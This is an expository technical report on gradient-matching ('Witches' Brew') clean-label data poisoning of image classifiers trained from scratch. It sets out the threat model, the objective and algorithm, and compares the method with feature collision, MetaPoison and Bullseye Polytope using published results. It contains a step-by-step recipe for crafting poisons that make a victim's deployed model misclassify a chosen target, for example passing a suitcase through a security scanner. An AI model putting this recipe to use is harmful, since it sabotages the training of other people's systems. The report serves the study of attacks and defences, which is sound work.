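# Gradient-matching data poisoning of neural networks trained from scratch

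## Clean-label poisoning and the problem of training from scratch

In data poisoning, an attacker alters part of a training set so that a machine-learning model someone else trains on it makes a mistake the attacker planned. Gradient matching is a way of poisoning image classifiers by making small changes to a few correctly labelled training images. A model trained on them mislabels one chosen test image, which the attacker never alters. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which was the first to cause this kind of planned error in modern networks that start from random weights and train on all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

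### Training and fine-tuning

An image classifier is a function that maps an image's pixels to a score for each class, using many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The loss measures how badly those scores fit the correct label, and training changes the parameters until the average loss over the training images is low. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to all the parameters. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, then computes a new gradient and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Most people who train classifiers also randomly crop and flip the images during training, which is called data augmentation.

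Training from scratch starts from random parameters, whereas fine-tuning takes a network already trained on other data and adapts it to a new task. The form of fine-tuning that needs the least compute freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers serve as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer learns to separate the classes using those features.

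Training from scratch is harder to poison than fine-tuning. If the victim fine-tunes a public network, the attacker has a copy of most of the final model before the attack begins, whereas a victim who trains from scratch has no weights yet when the attacker releases the images. The harder case also matters in practice because, as Huang, Geiping and colleagues point out in *MetaPoison* (2020), people tend to fine-tune on small, curated datasets, while the large datasets for training from scratch often come from the open web, where anyone can leave an image for a scraper to collect.

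### The attack

Geiping and colleagues illustrate the threat with a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to pass one particular suitcase as safe, and can alter a small fraction of the training images but not their labels. A human inspector checks the whole training set, notices nothing odd in the altered images and labels them correctly. The operator trains the system, checks it on validation images as usual and deploys it. The system works normally on other luggage but classifies the attacker's suitcase as safe.

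In this report's terms, the image of the suitcase is the target, "safe" is the adversarial label, and the operator is the victim. The poisons are the altered training images. They come from the class of the adversarial label, so here they are pictures of harmless luggage. The budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, usually below 1%. The perturbation bound ε is the maximum change to any pixel value, typically 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. This kind of attack is clean-label because the poisons still look like their true class and carry its label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term by the attacker's lack of control over labels. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, since an attacker who cannot set an image's label has to keep the image looking like its true class.

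In the basic gray-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's network but not its initial weights, the order of the training images or the random augmentations. In a black-box setting, the architecture is unknown too. Poison success is the share of victim networks that give the target the adversarial label. A target assigned to a third class counts as a failure.

Several neighbouring attacks need different powers or have different aims:

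- In an evasion attack the attacker alters the test image and leaves the training data alone.
- In label flipping the attacker changes the labels of training examples and leaves the images as they were.
- In a backdoor attack the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later has to add the same pattern to the test image.
- An availability attack lowers accuracy across the board, which ordinary validation would reveal.

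Targeted poisoning has almost no visible effect on validation results. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, attribute this to the capacity of deep networks, which can memorise odd examples without getting noticeably worse on ordinary ones. The appendix to *MetaPoison* compares 72 networks trained on clean data with 72 trained at a poison budget of 0.5% and 72 at 5%. The training and validation accuracy curves of the three groups were indistinguishable, although nearly all the networks at 5% misclassified the target.

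The attack would be harder at a real checkpoint than in the luggage example, because it targets one fixed image and a scanner would produce a slightly different image of the suitcase each time. An exact match is not strictly necessary, since *MetaPoison* reports double-digit success rates against more than ten altered versions of one target and against five separate targets at once. But the attacker still needs a good idea in advance of what the victim's camera will capture.

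### A minimisation inside a minimisation

If the attacker could simply add the target to the training set under the wrong label, there would be little to solve, because a deep network can fit almost any example. The clean-label condition rules this out, and the attacker has to get the same effect from small changes to other images. Following Geiping and colleagues, let $F(x,\theta)$ be the network's output for image $x$ with parameters $\theta$, let $\mathcal L$ be the loss, and let $\Delta_i$ be the perturbation of training image $x_i$. For a target $x^t$ and adversarial label $y^{\text{adv}}$ the task is

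$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The set $\mathcal C$ defines the attacker's limits. No entry of any $\Delta_i$ exceeds ε in size, and $\Delta_i$ is zero for every image outside the budget. The expression on the right is the ordinary training that the victim carries out. The expression on the left is the adversarial loss, which is low when the trained network gives the target the adversarial label. The perturbations affect this loss only through the weights $\theta(\Delta)$ that training produces, so the problem is bilevel, with one optimisation nested inside another.

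To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how the trained weights would shift if a pixel of a poison changed. For simple models there is an exact answer. At the minimum of the training loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, its gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero as the poison moves. Differentiating that condition gives the gradient of the adversarial loss in the perturbations:

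$$\nabla_\Delta \mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = -\,(\nabla_\Delta\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}})\,(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The matrix in the middle, the Hessian, has a row and a column for every parameter. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) states that computing and inverting it for $p$ parameters takes time that grows as $p^3$ and memory that grows as $p^2$. With ten million parameters, the matrix would have a hundred trillion entries. Methods that avoid forming it still assume that training has reached its minimum almost exactly. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the early attacks on classical models made the same assumption. This is reasonable for a support vector machine or a logistic regression,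 whose training loss has a single lowest value that an algorithm can find, but not for a deep network, which has no such minimum and which nobody trains to that precision.

The other route is to differentiate backwards through every step of training, which requires the weights at each step. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing these weights by running gradient descent in reverse to recompute them, over a truncated run of at most a few hundred steps. On a spam-filtering task, their poisons raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. According to Huang and colleagues, the approach did not work on deep networks.

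A general theorem gives limited support to the same conclusion. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the outer function is linear and the inner one quadratic, as *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes. But this result concerns the worst case, and an attacker needs only poisons that work, not the best possible ones.

The computational obstacle is smaller now than in 2020. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute exact gradients through entire training runs, for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. The algorithm keeps a few checkpoints and replays training from them to recover the states in between, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For standard training routines, however, these gradients were often infinite and generally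 useless for optimisation, because the outcome of training changes too abruptly with its inputs. Engstrom and colleagues had to redesign the training routine to make it smoother. They then built an availability attack that cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had cut it only to 91%.

This does not solve the targeted poisoner's problem, because the replay works only if the order of the data, the augmentations and every other random choice stay fixed. A victim who trains from scratch makes new random choices, so $\theta(\Delta)$ becomes a distribution over possible networks. Even a perfect gradient through one run is the gradient for a run that the victim will almost certainly not repeat.

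### Feature collision

Before 2020 the usual way round the bilevel problem was to ignore it and use a rule of thumb. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed feature collision. The attacker takes an ordinary image $b$ from the class of the adversarial label and looks for a poison $x$ that minimises

$$\|f(x)-f(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2,$$

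where $f$ is the feature extractor. The second term keeps the poison looking like $b$, so that it gets the label of $b$. The first makes its features nearly the same as the target's. If $f$ is frozen, the last layer sees a point with the adversarial label sitting almost on top of the target, and when it moves its boundary to classify the poison correctly, the target tends to end up on the same side.

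The rule works very well when the feature extractor is frozen. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, and attacked each of 1,099 test images with a single poison. All the attacks succeeded. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while overall accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points. They note that the perfect score was partly due to the set-up, because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 training images and so was bound to fit the poison.

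A single poison failed when all the layers were trained. In one test, the poison was an image of a frog and the target an image of an airplane, and the two overlapped in feature space before retraining, as intended. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs and the target was still among the airplanes, while the boundary between the classes had hardly moved. The overlap had depended on a flaw in the early layers that gave the frog image the features of an airplane. Because the poison is labeled "frog", training on it corrects that flaw, so the victim's training works against the attacker's objective.

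Shafahi and colleagues recovered a success rate of about 60% by using 50 poisons and blending a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each. They call this setting end-to-end training, which can mislead, because they fine-tuned all the layers of a pretrained network for only ten epochs at a very low learning rate. Later variants surround the target with several poisons in feature space instead of placing one on top of it. This idea, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), helps when the attacker is unsure which feature extractor the victim has. These variants still need an extractor to start from, and *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, still tests feature collision and one of the variants on the assumption that the attacker knows which extractor the victim will fine-tune.

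A feature-collision attacker builds poisons using one network's features, but a victim who trains from scratch ends up with a different network. Huang and colleagues tried these poisons on three architectures trained from random weights and had no success at any budget. Geiping and colleagues later put the same objective into their own, stronger attack procedure. It succeeded in 1.25% of cases (one victim out of 80) on the 18-layer ResNet-18 and in 52.5% on a six-layer network. The perturbation bound was also looser for the smaller network (32, against 16 for the larger), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Feature collision can work from scratch, but it fails on the deeper networks that people actually use.

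### MetaPoison and its cost

MetaPoison, the method of Huang and colleagues, was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. It returns to the bilevel problem and approximates the inner part by looking only a little way ahead. Starting from a surrogate model, that is, a network the attacker has trained, with weights $\theta_0$, it simulates two steps of the victim's training on the poisoned data and then adjusts the poisons to lower the adversarial loss at the end of them:

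$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0,\Delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1,\Delta),\qquad \Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\eta\,\nabla_\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. Differentiating through the simulated steps is called unrolling. Two steps are a tiny fraction of a training run, and the poisons are not expected to change the target's class that quickly. In one test in the appendix to *MetaPoison*, optimisation reduced the adversarial loss after two steps from about 9 to about 4, but the target changes class only when this loss falls below zero. Each time the network trains on the poisons, its weights shift slightly, and these shifts add up over a full training run.

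Poisons made on a single surrogate did not work on new networks because they overfitted to that one set of weights. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the adversarial loss over an ensemble of 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch of its training. After each update of the poisons, they trained every surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reached the end of its schedule restarted from new random weights. The ensemble matters most. With it, two to nine unrolled steps gave about the same success, and restarting the surrogates raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. With a budget of 1%, a bound of 8 and a slight colour shift, the attack succeeded against 40% to 90% of victims, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. It also had some success against a commercial Google service.

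The ensemble is also why the method needs so much computation. Each unrolled step has to imitate the victim's training, so it uses the clean images as well as the poisons. Geiping and colleagues estimate that each step takes about as much computation as one epoch of normal training. They calculate the total for the whole attack as follows.

| Part of the computation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two unrolled steps and one clean update | 3 |
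| Differentiating back through the unrolled steps | × 2 |
| Updates of the poisons | × 60 |
| Surrogate models | × 24 |
| Product | 8,640 epochs |
| Training the surrogates to their staggered starting points | + 253 epochs |
| Total as printed | 8,893 epochs |

The surrogates start at epochs 0 to 23, which add up to 276, not 253, so the total should be 8,916 epochs rather than 8,893. A larger quibble is that the factor of two also covers the clean update, which doesn't need to be differentiated through. Without doubling that update, the total would be about 7,500 epochs. On any of these counts, the attacker does far more work than the victim. Geiping and colleagues train their victims for 40 epochs, so 8,893 epochs would be enough to train more than 220 complete models.

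Huang and colleagues describe their method as much less computationally demanding. They count 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, fewer than the 12,000 they attribute to feature collision, and report about six GPU-hours to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10. Their pass count leaves out the clean updates and the initial training of the surrogates. More importantly, because it is calculated per poison, it omits the clean images that have to go through the network alongside the poisons, whereas feature collision processes only the poison and the target.

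Six GPU-hours is manageable for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. But an epoch takes more compute on a larger dataset, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days for a ResNet-18. Gradient matching avoids this computation by comparing the gradient of the poisons with that of the target at one fixed set of weights, without using the clean images.

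## Gradient matching: the objective and the algorithm

Adding a mislabelled copy of the target to the training set would work because training steps along its gradient would lower the adversarial loss. The attacker cannot add that image, but an image affects training only through its gradients, so a different set of images with the same gradient would change the weights in the same way. Gradient matching searches for small perturbations that turn correctly labelled images into such a set.

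### The matching condition

Geiping and colleagues write the aim as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\ \approx\ \frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

The left side is the adversarial gradient, which is the gradient of the loss on the target, with the adversarial label, with respect to the network's weights. The right side is the average gradient of the $P$ poisons, whose true labels $y_i$ all equal $y^{\text{adv}}$. Both sides are vectors with one entry per weight, about eleven million for a ResNet-18. If the two sides were equal at every $\theta$ that the victim's training passes through, training on the poisons would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled target.

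No fixed set of images can achieve this, because the length of the gradients changes dramatically over a training run. Geiping and colleagues therefore ignore the length and match only the direction. They also match it at a single $\theta$, the weights of a surrogate trained on clean data. Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial gradient and $g_{\text{poi}}(\Delta)$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients. The alignment loss is

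$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_{\text{poi}}(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}(\Delta)\|}.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors), and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and changes $\Delta$ to minimize $\mathcal B$.

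The direction of the poisons' gradient matters because, if the victim takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against it, the adversarial loss changes by approximately $-\alpha\langle g_{\text{adv}},g_{\text{poi}}\rangle$. The loss therefore falls whenever the alignment is positive. This calculation covers one step from one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues give a convergence result for whole training runs, but it assumes that the alignment lasts.

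The alignment loss is closely related to the exact gradient of the bilevel problem, which was the product of a matrix of mixed derivatives, the inverse Hessian and the adversarial gradient. If one replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, the expression becomes

$$-\,(\nabla_\Delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}})\,g_{\text{adv}}\;=\;-\nabla_\Delta\,\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}},\,g_{\text{adv}}\rangle .$$

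The attacker can compute this gradient without forming a matrix, and following it downhill increases the inner product of the training gradient and the adversarial gradient. Unrolling one very short training step leads to the same expression, whereas MetaPoison unrolls two steps of ordinary length. Gradient matching keeps the part of the bilevel gradient that is easy to compute and drops the part that made the problem intractable. It also divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, which turns it into a cosine.

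The same expression shows why the attacker does not need the clean images. The training gradient is a sum over images, and the terms for the clean images do not contain $\Delta$, so differentiating with respect to $\Delta$ removes them. MetaPoison cannot drop these terms because its second simulated step starts from weights that already depend on the clean images.

The victim's gradient, however, includes contributions from the clean images. In their conference slides, Geiping and colleagues write the right side of the matching condition as an average over all $N$ training images, whereas the paper includes only the $P$ poisons. The two versions should point in similar directions at the weights of a well-trained surrogate, since the clean images' gradients nearly cancel once training has converged. These gradients do not cancel for a victim in the middle of training, and the alignment loss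 leaves out their contribution.

### An example with two pixels

Logistic regression on two-pixel images, without a bias term, is simple enough to work through by hand and shows what a poison needs for alignment. The model's score for class 1, or logit, is $w\cdot x$, and its probability for class 1 is $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is $(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y)\,x$.

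Let the current weights be $w=(2,-1)$ and the target $x^t=(0,1)$. The target's logit is −1, so the model gives it a 27% probability of class 1 and assigns it to class 0. The attacker wants class 1, so the adversarial gradient is $(0.269-1)(0,1)=(0,-0.731)$.

An ordinary image of class 1, $(1,0)$, has a logit of 2 and a gradient of $(-0.119,0)$. This gradient is perpendicular to the adversarial gradient, so the alignment is 0. Training on the image changes only the first weight, which doesn't affect the target's logit. If the attacker moves the image to $(0.7,0.3)$, its logit becomes 1.1, its gradient becomes $(-0.175,-0.075)$ and its alignment rises to 0.39. One gradient step of size 1 on the moved image changes the weights to $(2.175,-0.925)$ and raises the target's logit from −1 to about −0.925.

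| Image trained on, with label 1 | Alignment | Target's logit after one step | Steps until the target gets label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | never |
| Poison (0.7, 0.3) | 0.39 | −0.925 | 34 |
| Mislabelled target (0, 1) | 1 | −0.269 | 2 |

The poison works, but slowly, even though this example has no clean data to counteract it. The poison's gradient is not perfectly aligned with the target's, and it is only about a quarter as long (0.19 against 0.73) because the model already classifies the poison correctly and has little left to learn from it. The gradient shrinks further as the model fits the poison better. Any clean-label attack has this problem, since its poisons carry labels that a trained model already tends to predict.

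In this model, the gradient of any image with label 1 is a negative multiple of the image. The alignment between a poison and the target is therefore the cosine between the two images, whatever the weights are. This helps the attacker, because a match still holds when the weights change, but the only way to improve the match is to make the poison look more like the target. A change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 77 on the scale from 0 to 255, nearly five times the looser of the usual bounds.

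If the attacker could move the weights directly along the adversarial gradient, a single step of size 1.37 would be enough here. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, call this step size the poisoning distance and compute it for ResNet-18 networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They find that it helps predict, without running any attack, which adversarial label is easiest to induce for a given target. The adversarial gradient at one set of clean weights therefore gives some information about the outcome of a full training run on poisoned data.

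### Why a deep network leaves more room

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use gradients to define when two inputs are similar for a network. Suppose a training step changes the output $f$ for an input $x$ by a small amount. To first order, the output for another input $x'$ changes by that amount times

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2}.$$

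If this factor is large, the network cannot learn about $x$ without also changing its output for $x'$. Dividing by both lengths instead gives the cosine, which is symmetric.

For a network in which every connection has its own weight, Charpiat and colleagues expand the inner product into a sum over activations, the numbers that pass between layers:

$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')=\sum_i \lambda_i(x,x')\,a_i(x)\,a_i(x').$$

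Here $a_i$ is an activation, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the output depends, for both inputs, on the neurons that use it. The pixels are the first activations in this sum. In logistic regression they are the only ones, so the pixels have to match. A deep network has many later layers, where two images with quite different pixels can have similar activations. Small changes to the pixels can create this similarity. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, gave a frog image the features of an airplane this way.

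Convolutional networks loosen the requirement further because they apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so the gradient for a filter's weights is the sum of the contributions from all positions. Charpiat and colleagues show that for two images to have similar gradients, only the spatial averages of their first-layer activations, weighted by each activation's effect on the output, have to be similar. The activations at each position can differ.

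Charpiat and colleagues also prove that, without shared weights, two inputs with identical gradients must have identical activations wherever an activation affects the output. A single poison that matched the target's gradient exactly would therefore nearly have to be a copy of the target. But the attack needs only partial alignment, and it uses many poisons. A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 allows 500 poisons with 3,072 pixel values each, so the attacker can adjust about 1.5 million numbers within the bound.

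The attacker has more freedom in a deep network than in a linear model but loses the linear model's guarantee, because gradient alignment in a deep network depends on the weights. Poisons that match the target's gradient on the surrogate may therefore not match it on the victim.

Matching gradients in every layer also addresses a weakness of feature collision, which is that training undoes the collision by changing the early layers. Gradient matching includes those changes in its objective. The attacker chooses perturbations so that training on the poisons updates the network as nearly as possible in the way that would give the target the adversarial label.

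### The algorithm

Geiping and colleagues carry out the minimisation as follows.

1. The attacker obtains one surrogate trained on clean data and leaves its weights unchanged throughout.
2. The attacker picks $P$ training images of the adversarial class at random and computes the adversarial gradient of the target. Since the weights are fixed, this gradient stays the same for the whole attack.
3. Each perturbation starts from random values within the bound.
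4. The attacker runs the perturbed images through the surrogate, after randomly shifting, cropping and flipping them so that the poisons will survive the victim's augmentation. This gives the poisons' gradient and the alignment loss.
5. The attacker differentiates the alignment loss in every pixel of every perturbation and updates the perturbations with signed Adam. Any value that now exceeds the bound goes back to the bound, a step known as projection.
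6. The attacker repeats steps 4 and 5 for 250 updates in total.
7. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 6 from eight random starts and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest alignment loss.

Step 5 takes two backward passes, because the loss is itself built from a gradient. The first pass gives the derivatives with respect to the weights, and the second goes back through that calculation to show how those derivatives would change with each pixel. Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the size of each step using running averages of past derivatives and of their squares. In the signed version, it receives only the sign of each derivative, so a pixel with a tiny derivative counts as much as one with a large derivative. The steps still vary in size, because the running average of the signs is small for a pixel whose derivative keeps changing sign.

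Step 7 chooses among restarts using only the alignment loss on the surrogate, so the attacker does not have to train networks on the poisons to compare them. This requires much less computation, but alignment loss is only a proxy for the success rate, and a lower loss need not mean a higher success rate.

Gradient matching takes far less computation than MetaPoison. With 500 poisons, 250 updates process 125,000 images, equivalent to 2.5 epochs of CIFAR-10, and all eight restarts process the equivalent of 20 epochs. Each image takes more computation than in ordinary training because of the second backward pass, but MetaPoison needs the equivalent of nearly 9,000 epochs. The saving grows as the poison budget shrinks. At 0.1%, a typical budget for ImageNet, one restart processes the equivalent of a quarter of an epoch, and eight restarts process the equivalent of two.

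For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues used publicly available pretrained networks as surrogates instead of training their own. The attack took less than four GPU-hours, whereas they estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days. The attacker needs only the images to be poisoned and a trained surrogate, not the whole training set.

### The same loss in a privacy attack

The alignment loss comes from work on federated learning, where users keep their images on their own devices and send only gradients to a central server, which uses them to train a shared network. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) showed that the server can often reconstruct a user's image from its gradient. The server starts with an arbitrary image and changes its pixels until its gradient points in the same direction as the one the user sent. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity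 between the two gradients, plus a penalty that discourages noisy images. The attack also uses signed Adam.

Poisoning becomes a version of this problem if the poisoner uses a single poison and removes the perturbation bound by setting ε to 255. The poisoner can then search freely for an image with the same gradient direction as the mislabelled target. As Geiping and colleagues point out in the appendix to *Witches' Brew*, the solution is the target itself, so the unbounded objective leads to the obvious attack of adding the mislabelled target to the training set. This is a useful consistency check, but it does not show that a good match exists within a bound of 8 or 16.

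The match is also imperfect in practice. For a trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, the reconstructions in *Inverting Gradients* had an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 decibels. The images were recognisable but far from exact. Some reconstructions of larger photographs were good, but the reconstruction of a black swan photograph revealed almost nothing.

Bisberg and Rose, in their analysis of *Witches' Brew*, describe gradient alignment more generally as a computationally light substitute for solving bilevel problems. Their other example is dataset condensation, which builds a small training set whose gradients match those of a much larger one.

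### Loss, steps, width and pretraining

Geiping and colleagues varied the main design choices one at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. Each success rate is an average over ten random pairs of target and adversarial class, with eight newly trained victims per pair.

| Version of the attack | Poison success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: cosine, cross-entropy, 250 updates | 91.25% | 6.14 |
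| Carlini-Wagner loss in place of cross-entropy | 77.5% | 9.32 |
| Squared Euclidean distance in place of cosine | 61.25% | 9.75 |
| 50 updates | 40% | 10.87 |

The number of updates matters most to the attack's success. Using a fifth as many cuts the success rate by more than half, even with eight restarts. Each update takes little compute, so an attacker has little reason to use fewer.

The Carlini-Wagner loss, which MetaPoison uses as its adversarial loss, measures how far the score of the adversarial class falls below the highest score among the other classes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the desired class. The results with the two losses differ by about 14 points, which is only slightly larger than the standard error of roughly 11 (treating the two averages as independent). The experiment therefore gives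 no reason to use the Carlini-Wagner loss, but it doesn't clearly show that it is worse.

Minimising the squared Euclidean distance between the gradients is the direct way to satisfy the matching condition, since it matches their lengths as well as their directions. Cosine distance compares only the directions. *Inverting Gradients* argues for ignoring length because the length of an image's gradient mostly reflects how well the network already fits the image, whereas the direction determines how a training step on that image would change the prediction for another.

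The algebra points to a further problem. If $c$ is the cosine between the two gradients, the squared distance is

$$\|g_{\text{adv}}\|^2+\|g_{\text{poi}}\|^2-2c\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|,$$

where $g_{\text{poi}}$ now stands for the average gradient of the poisons. For a positive $c$ this is smallest when the poisons' gradient is $c$ times as long as the adversarial gradient. If $c$ is zero or negative, it is smallest when the poisons' gradient vanishes. As long as the alignment is poor, the optimiser can therefore reduce the Euclidean loss by making the poisons easier to classify, which does nothing to the target.

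The Euclidean distance may help in other circumstances. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) argues that the cosine alone is not always the best choice, because correctly labelled poisons start out with short gradients and lengthening them does not lower the cosine loss. It adds a Euclidean term to that loss and reports better performance and generalisation when the distance is smaller at the same cosine. The two-pixel example fits this argument. At an alignment of 0.39, a poison gradient of length 0.29 would minimise the distance. The actual length was 0.19, so a Euclidean term would lengthen it. The paper's result does not contradict the ablation by Geiping and colleagues, who replaced the cosine with the distance and did not try the two together.

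Which loss works better also depends on the network's width, meaning the number of channels in its layers. A standard ResNet-18 has a base width of 64. Geiping and colleagues found that the Euclidean loss was more successful when they reduced this to less than 16, while the cosine loss was more successful in wider networks. Increasing the width improved the success of only the cosine loss. They interpret this to mean that the cosine loss can exploit the greater representational power of a wide network, but they do not test this explanation separately.

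*Inverting Gradients* contains a similar reversal. On a small, smooth, untrained network, an earlier method with the Euclidean loss reconstructed images far better than the cosine method, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 46 decibels compared with 18. On a trained ResNet, the earlier method reached only 7 decibels, compared with 14 for the cosine method. The two methods also used different optimisers, so the loss alone may not account for the difference. Here too, reconstructions improved with width, from about 19 decibels at 16 channels to almost 23 at 128, provided the attacker ran several restarts.

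The last choice is how long to train the surrogate. With a perturbation bound of 16, the attack could work well with a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs, half as long as the victims. With a bound of 8, success kept rising with further training, so an attacker who has to keep the perturbations small benefits from training the surrogate longer.

### Other objectives in the same procedure

The success of the method could in principle come from the surrounding procedure, with its restarts and differentiable augmentation, and owe little to the alignment loss. Geiping and colleagues checked this by keeping the procedure and replacing the loss with two older objectives. One was the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues. The other was the objective that Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, developed for attacks on fine-tuning. For a single surrogate with feature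 extractor $\phi$ and $P$ poisons $x_j$, it minimises

$$\frac{\big\|\phi(x^t)-\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}\phi(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi(x^t)\|^2}.$$

The average of the poisons' features should therefore match the target's features. An earlier attack only required the target to lie somewhere among the poisons, and the optimisation stopped improving once the target was just inside their edge. The bullseye objective puts the target in the centre, which leaves more margin if the victim's features differ from the surrogate's.

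The bullseye objective is a good test of gradient matching because both compare a combined quantity for all the poisons with the same quantity for the target, but they differ in the layers they cover. For an image with features $\phi(x)$, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the prediction error multiplied by $\phi(x)$, so matching features largely matches the last layer's part of the gradient. The other layers affect the bullseye objective only through these features.

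| Method | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Full MetaPoison, original code | 35% | 42.5% |

On the ResNet-18, the two feature-based objectives almost never succeed, even with the same restarts, augmentation and number of updates as gradient matching, so the alignment loss must account for most of the difference. On the six-layer network, the gap between gradient matching and the bullseye objective is smaller than the standard error of either figure. This pattern would be expected if the layers before the last matter more in a deep network, though the difference in bounds again makes the comparison less certain.

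MetaPoison differs from gradient matching in more than its loss, so its figures are harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues ran the original code with its 24 surrogates, and the poisons seemed to overfit at a bound of 32. For the six-layer network, the table gives MetaPoison's result at a bound of 16, which was somewhat better. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that the overfitting may be due to tuning, because Huang and colleagues had developed the method for a bound of 8 combined with a colour shift.

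Augmentation may also contribute to the gap. The default experiments in *MetaPoison* leave it off, while the victims in this comparison use it. Against such victims, gradient matching succeeded only 32.5% of the time when the attacker did not apply augmentation while making the poisons. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, though it used an ensemble and gradient matching used a single surrogate. The comparison shows that gradient matching as a complete method is more effective in this setting and needs far less computation, but not that the alignment loss approximates the bilevel problem better than two unrolled steps do.

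Feature-based objectives sometimes succeed against networks trained from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a benchmark by another group in which gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials on CIFAR-10 and every other attack in less than 3%. On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope, though designed for fine-tuning, succeeded in 44% of trials, 12 percentage points more than gradient matching. The advantage of gradient matching therefore depends on the dataset and the network, and Bullseye Polytope's near-total failure on the ResNet-18 does not generalize to all training from scratch.

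## Why matched gradients should mislead the victim, premise by premise

To first order, a training step of size $\alpha$ changes the adversarial loss by $-\alpha\langle g,g_{\text{adv}}\rangle$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the training loss over the whole training set, clean and poisoned. One step has almost no effect, so the attack needs the inner product to stay positive through most of a training run that starts from weights the attacker has never seen. Proposition 1 of *Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, is a theorem about whole runs. Its printed statement contains an easily repaired error, and real training violates most of its premises, though some violations matter much more than others.

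### Proposition 1 and the descent lemma

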